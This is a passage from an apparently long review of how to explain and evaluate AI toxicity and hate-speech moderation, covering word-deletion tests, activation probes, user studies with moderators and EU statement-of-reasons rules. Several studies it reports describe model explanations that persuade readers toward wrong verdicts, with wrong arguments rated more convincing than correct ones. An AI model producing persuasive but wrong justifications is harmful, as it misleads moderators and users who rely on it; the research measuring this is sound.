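Deleting words also breaks sentences. LIME, a common method for finding the words behind a label, has this problem because it removes words at random and measures how the prediction changes. *LIME-LLM* (2026) instead has a language model fill the gaps with fluent replacements, such as a neutral term for a slur. On HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, this raised the score for ranking important words from 0.34 to 0.63. That is still not a strong score, since chance is 0.5.

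Safety training also interferes with these tests. A rival method that paraphrases whole sentences failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, possibly because the language model's safety filters blocked some of the rewriting. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that unnatural edits can trigger refusals, and that a model may ignore the edited text and answer from what it learned in training. Self-generated counterfactuals are a particular problem for harmless posts, because the model has to write a toxic version, which its developers have usually trained it not to do.

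### Probing the model's activations

All these tests compare one output with another. Mothilal and colleagues accept the objection that, for free-text explanations, such comparisons measure only whether a model is consistent with itself. The alternative is to examine the model's internal computations.

At each layer, a language model represents a text as long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from these numbers while the model stays unchanged. It multiplies each number in a list *h* by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*, which gives the score *w* · *h* + *b*. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until toxic texts tend to score above zero and harmless ones below it. *DAPI* (2025) trains probes on a model's last layer to find a separate direction for each category of toxicity. If a probe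 also works on new texts, the activations contain information that separates toxic texts from harmless ones.

In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) tested probes on ToxicChat, a set of about 10,000 messages that people sent to chatbots. Their simplest probe, which pools the activations and applies a linear classifier, had an F1 of 0.74 with Llama 3.2 3B and 0.77 with GPT-OSS-20B. Larger probes that learn which words and layers to use reached 0.85 and 0.86. But the simple Llama probe had an F1 of only 0.53 on ToxicChat when it was trained on a different safety dataset, probably because it had learned features of that dataset that don't indicate toxicity elsewhere.

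Probes can also show where in a model the information appears. In *HatePrototypes*, Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) used a method similar to a linear probe. They averaged the activations for hateful posts and for harmless ones, then gave each new post the label of the nearer average. They conclude that implicit hate takes more layers to recognize than explicit hate. Their comparison of HateXplain with the Social Bias Inference Corpus supports this, but their other results are mixed. One of their two main models needed fewer layers for the Implicit Hate Corpus than for either explicit dataset.

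A model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can read from it. A probe could probably learn to tell long posts from short ones, but that wouldn't mean the model labels posts by their length. Proskurina and colleagues report a case in which a model may not have used helpful information. On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the verdicts of a small version of Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.52, while comparing the same model's activations with the two averages gave 0.70. Part of the gap may come from different standards, since the averages reflect the dataset's labels, while Llama Guard was judging whether content was unsafe in general.

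To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for generating toxic text, not for labeling it. They chose attention heads either by how accurately a probe could read toxicity from them or by an estimate of how much they caused it, then shifted those heads' activations away from toxicity. For Llama 3 8B on prompts based on ToxiGen, the average toxicity score fell from 0.25 to 0.21 with the heads chosen by probe accuracy and to 0.18 with those chosen by the causal estimate. The causal estimate did better in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so the most readable heads were apparently not always the most influential. The differences were often small, though, and when people rated 60 of Llama's outputs, the two methods differed by about one toxic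 text.

Editing activations can also damage the text, as deleting words does. The strongest intervention on Llama nearly eliminated toxicity on one dataset but cut the fluency rating by more than two thirds.

For the sentence about the building, researchers could look for the activations that link "them" to immigrants, change those activations to link it to drummers instead without editing the text, and check whether the label changes. That would test the stated reason more directly than rewriting the sentence. None of these probing studies compared a model's activations with the reasons it gave for a toxicity label.

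## What explanations do for human moderators

Moderators can't inspect a model's activations and rarely have time to test edited versions of a post, so they have to read the explanation and decide whether to believe it. A good explanation might lead to better decisions, faster decisions or a better understanding of the post, but these don't always go together. For example, a moderator who accepted every explanation at a glance would work very fast but repeat all the model's mistakes.

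Few experiments have measured any of this with toxic text, and the main ones date from 2023 and 2024. They used either models that are now several generations old or explanations that were not written by a model.

### Expert and model explanations in BiasX

Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023), in *BIASX*, had 454 crowd workers play the role of moderators and judge 30 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Ten posts were easy. The other 20 had fooled a toxicity classifier. Ten of these were subtly toxic, and ten only looked toxic, such as a rant about autumn rain in capital letters and swear words. Each worker saw one of four things alongside the posts:

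- no explanation
- only the name of the targeted group, which a model supplied
- a full explanation that the researchers had written
- a full explanation by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022

The full explanations of toxic posts named the group and the implied stereotype. For harmless posts, they gave a reason to leave the post alone, such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate."

The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts, 7.7 points on the posts that only looked toxic and 4.7 points overall. GPT-3.5's explanations helped less, partly because many were wrong. The researchers' explanations count as 100% correct, as expected, since the researchers had also checked the posts' labels.

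| Posts | GPT-3.5's explanations correct | Workers correct with them | Workers correct with the researchers' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 60% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Only looked toxic | 90% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| All | 83.3% | 77.4% | 80.4% |

It is unclear whether GPT-3.5's explanations helped workers judge the subtly toxic posts. The abstract reports a gain of 2.4 points, which would leave them 4.8 points behind the researchers' explanations, but the gap in the table is 7.7 points. If the table uses the same measure as the reported gains, workers were right about 56.9% of the time without explanations and slightly less often with GPT-3.5's.

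This average combines large positive and negative effects on individual posts. One post stereotyped transgender people, and 39.7% of workers without an explanation flagged it. GPT-3.5's explanation raised that share by 20.5 points, slightly more than the researchers' explanation did. GPT-3.5 called another toxic post harmless, and 39.8% of workers who saw this explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those without an explanation.

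Even with a correct explanation, workers disagreed with the official answer on more than a third of the subtly toxic posts. Some of these disagreements are reasonable. One of the posts is a joke that in Alabama, a dating site and an ancestry site are the same website. A worker could understand the joke and still consider it harmless teasing.

The explanations also slowed people down. The median time per post was 10.6 seconds without an explanation and about 15 seconds with either type of full explanation. Showing only the group's name, a word or two, added four seconds without improving accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people spent the extra time thinking rather than reading.

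The study's only evidence about understanding is the workers' own impressions. About 78% of those who read the researchers' explanations agreed that they had become more aware of subtle stereotypes. The figure was 77% for those who read GPT-3.5's explanations, even though four in ten of its explanations of subtly toxic posts were wrong.

### How GPT-3 swayed readers

Over-reliance usually means accepting an AI system's incorrect output. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) tested for it more directly by having GPT-3 explain why a tweet was hateful and, separately, why it was not. They did this for 100 tweets from HateXplain, half with a majority label of "hateful" and half "normal." For the study, 2,400 people rated the tweets' hatefulness and the explanations' quality from 1 to 5.

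When GPT-3 correctly argued that a tweet was hateful, its explanations averaged 3.85 for fluency and 3.60 for persuasiveness. But for normal tweets, explanations that wrongly argued the tweet was hateful scored higher than correct ones on all four qualities in the survey, including persuasiveness (3.37 against 3.03) and soundness (3.49 against 3.14). This gap almost disappeared when GPT-3 reasoned step by step. Some of the normal tweets contained slurs, which probably made the wrong argument easier to make. Still, a developer who chose explanations by these ratings would often have picked the wrong verdict.

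The explanations also changed how hateful people considered the tweets. These are the average ratings with the simpler of the two prompts.

| Tweets | No explanation | Argues hateful | Argues not hateful | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.16 | 3.64 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Hateful | 3.96 | 3.94 | 3.57 | 3.97 |

The paper also reports that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. The shifts in the table are better evidence that explanations swayed people, because the 20% figure comes from a comparison with three other people who rated the same tweet without an explanation, not with the tweet's original label. Three new raters without an explanation would also have disagreed with the first three on some tweets, and the study had no such group. Some of the changes may also have been corrections.

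Showing both arguments returned the averages to their original levels, but many individual verdicts still changed. Fewer changed when GPT-3 argued each side step by step. Those pairs of arguments averaged 173 words, though, and 69 of the 300 people who rated them didn't scroll to the end, so moderators with long queues might not either.

### Professional moderators and speed

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each judged 800 posts without explanations, 800 with generic explanations and 800 with structured ones. A generic explanation was the policy rule the post supposedly broke. A structured one tagged parts of the post. In "immigrants are parasites," it would tag "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanizing comparison.

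Generic explanations had no effect on speed. Structured ones saved an average of 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, which adds up to 18 minutes over 800 posts that took about four hours. With structured explanations, nine moderators were significantly faster, three were slower and 13 showed no clear change. All three who slowed down had started with the structured explanations, so they may still have been getting used to the posts.

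Neither type of explanation changed accuracy significantly. The most important test was the 10% of posts that did not break the policy but came with an explanation of why they did. The moderators were no more likely to get these posts wrong than they were without an explanation. They may have been harder to mislead than crowd workers because they knew the policy well, but tagged words are also less persuasive than a fluent paragraph. The study can't separate these two reasons.

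The researchers took the explanations from an existing dataset and improved them by hand. The explanations were correct for 80% of the posts, while the best model available for the task had an F1 of 0.53. The 7.4% is therefore an estimate of what a much better model could save. Current models may be that good, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with explanations written by those models.

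After the experiment, 84% of the moderators preferred the structured explanations. When they had generic ones, 80% looked at them only when in doubt and 12% ignored them, which is understandable because a moderator who already knows the policy learns little from rereading it.

### What ratings leave out

Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024), in *Is Explanation All You Need?*, surveyed 15 AI researchers, none of them recruited as moderators. The participants first rated how useful and trustworthy they would find a system that explains its labels. They then spent up to an hour assessing explanations from four open models (Flan-Alpaca, Flan-T5, mT0 and Llama 2) and answered again. Their usefulness ratings fell by 48% and their trustworthiness ratings by 64%.

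These models were weak even by the standards of 2024, so the results are poor evidence about current models, but the participants' preferences may still hold. Eleven of the 15 wanted explanations that fit human reasoning (plausibility), and three wanted ones that reflect the model's reasoning (faithfulness).

A newer study, *Explain the Flag* (2026), had 18 annotators rate explanations of hate speech by Claude and Llama models. They gave lower ratings to explanations of wrong verdicts, which suggests that people can spot a bad explanation. But the annotators had helped create the test data, so they may already have formed their own opinions of the posts, while a moderator usually reads a post and its explanation together for the first time. The ratings also don't show whether an explanation would have changed anyone's decision, and neither do the annotator checks that Hu and Lee used to validate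 HateXScore.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the BiasX, GPT-3 or Snapchat experiments with current models. *MoMoE* (2025), which proposes an AI system to assist moderators, notes that there is little research on people and language models moderating together.

The closest recent experiment concerns users who report illegal posts. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, showed 450 people in Germany a feed that contained two illegal posts, involving offenses such as hate speech, incitement or drug sales. Participants had to choose the law each post broke and write down their reasons. One group worked unaided, another saw a single suggested law with a short rationale, and the third saw arguments for and against several laws, with none preselected. The two groups with AI help received correct advice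 for one post and deliberately wrong advice for the other.

| Outcome | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was right, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, these rates mean that the single suggestion would produce more correct reports only if the AI was right more than about 86% of the time. The most damaging errors were suggestions of a closely related law, and these errors are also the hardest to notice.

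The arguments for and against led to better choices, but two coders who rated the reasons participants wrote found no reliable difference between the three groups. If those reasons reflect how well participants understood the posts, neither kind of help improved their understanding.

The experiment doesn't show that the arguments themselves prevented mistakes, because the third group also had no highlighted answer to accept, and that alone might have made people more careful. A fourth group that saw a neutral list of laws, each with a short description, would help separate the two effects. Because the researchers planted the errors, the study tests ways of presenting advice rather than the quality of any current model's explanations.

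In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to point out relevant information that an existing recommendation had missed, instead of justifying the recommendation, which mostly gives moderators reasons to agree with it. They report that this improved people's decisions in a preregistered study of content moderation.

### How to tell help from persuasion

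An explanation can improve average accuracy just by making people agree with the model more often. Let *q* be the share of the model's verdicts that are right, *a* the share of right verdicts that people accept, and *b* the share of wrong verdicts that they accept. If there are only two possible verdicts,

accuracy = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *b*)

Suppose people who see only the verdicts accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, and a persuasive explanation raises these rates to 90% and 60%. If the model is right 90% of the time, their accuracy rises from 78% to 85%. If it is right half the time, their accuracy falls from 70% to 65%. The explanations are equally persuasive in both cases, so a study with a very accurate model would make them look helpful. An explanation that helps people check the verdict should lead them to accept more of the right verdicts and fewer of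 the wrong ones.

Researchers therefore need to include plenty of wrong verdicts and report results separately for right and wrong ones. Outside moderation, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gave participants science problems for which half of the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw only the answer, so the effect of the explanation can be separated from that of the answer. BiasX had no group that saw only a verdict. Its explanations did not state a verdict but often implied one, so some of the benefit may have come from the implied verdict rather than the reasons.

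*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared explanations with predictions alone, though it did not involve toxicity. The explanations seemed to make people rely more on the AI without making their decisions more accurate on average. Fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive.

Another option is to record people's opinions before they see the explanation. In *Graphionale* (2026), participants answered a question, read a model's rationale and could then revise their answer. Five of the 15 rationales supported a wrong answer. This design lets researchers count how many people switch from a right answer to a wrong one after reading an explanation, or the reverse. However, people may stick to an answer once they have given it, while a busy moderator may read the explanation before forming any opinion.

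Varying the label and the reason separately would also help. Muscato and colleagues had people rate explanations that covered all four combinations of right and wrong labels with right and wrong marked words, and a test of decisions could use the same combinations. A moderator who checks the explanation should be able to accept a right label and still reject a wrong reason for it.

For the sentence about the building, researchers could show moderators the thread about trombone players with an explanation that the remark attacks immigrants. Moderators who used the explanation to decide what to check would look for immigrants in the thread, find only trombonists and reject the explanation. Those who approved it would have been persuaded by a claim they could have disproved by glancing at the thread.

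### The duty to give users reasons

In the European Union, platforms must also explain their decisions to the users whose content they restrict. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when a service removes, demotes or otherwise restricts content because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms.

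The statement must identify the restriction and disclose any use of automated tools. It must also describe the facts behind the decision, name the law or term that the content breaks, explain why it does so and tell the user how to challenge the decision. This information must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances." *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the law provides no benchmark for that standard, so platforms largely decide for themselves how much detail to give.

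Many platforms give very little explanation for their moderation decisions. They have to submit their statements about these decisions to a public database. Ranucci and colleagues cite an estimate that over 99.8% of the statements refer to the platform's own terms rather than a law, and research that found the free-text explanations were often formulaic.

Vague reasons can have legal consequences. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, X restricted a user's account and at first gave the user only a general reply. X later admitted that it had wrongly associated one of the user's posts with child sexual exploitation. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court held that Article 17 covers such hidden restrictions and awarded the user damages. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes this as apparently the first ruling on the duty to state reasons.

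A model's free-text explanation could supply the part that platforms' statements most often lack. The neighbor could learn what is wrong with the post from an explanation such as "The remark suggests that immigrants are bad neighbors and make a building worse." This explanation doesn't meet the duty by itself because it omits the rule, the role of automation and the means of appeal, but a platform could add these automatically. If the neighbors had been discussing trombonists rather than immigrants, the explanation would be false, but the user could point out the mistake, which they couldn't do if they were told only that the post "violates our community standards."

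Whether the explanation has to be faithful is less clear. Article 17 requires the reasons behind the platform's decision and does not mention a model's internal computations. If a moderator reads the explanation, agrees with it and removes the post on that basis, the explanation can reasonably be called the platform's reason. But the faulty classifier that flags any text containing "one of them" might remove the post automatically, with a second model writing the statement. The user could then refute the stated reason and win the appeal, and the classifier could still remove "one of them is a cellist" the next day.
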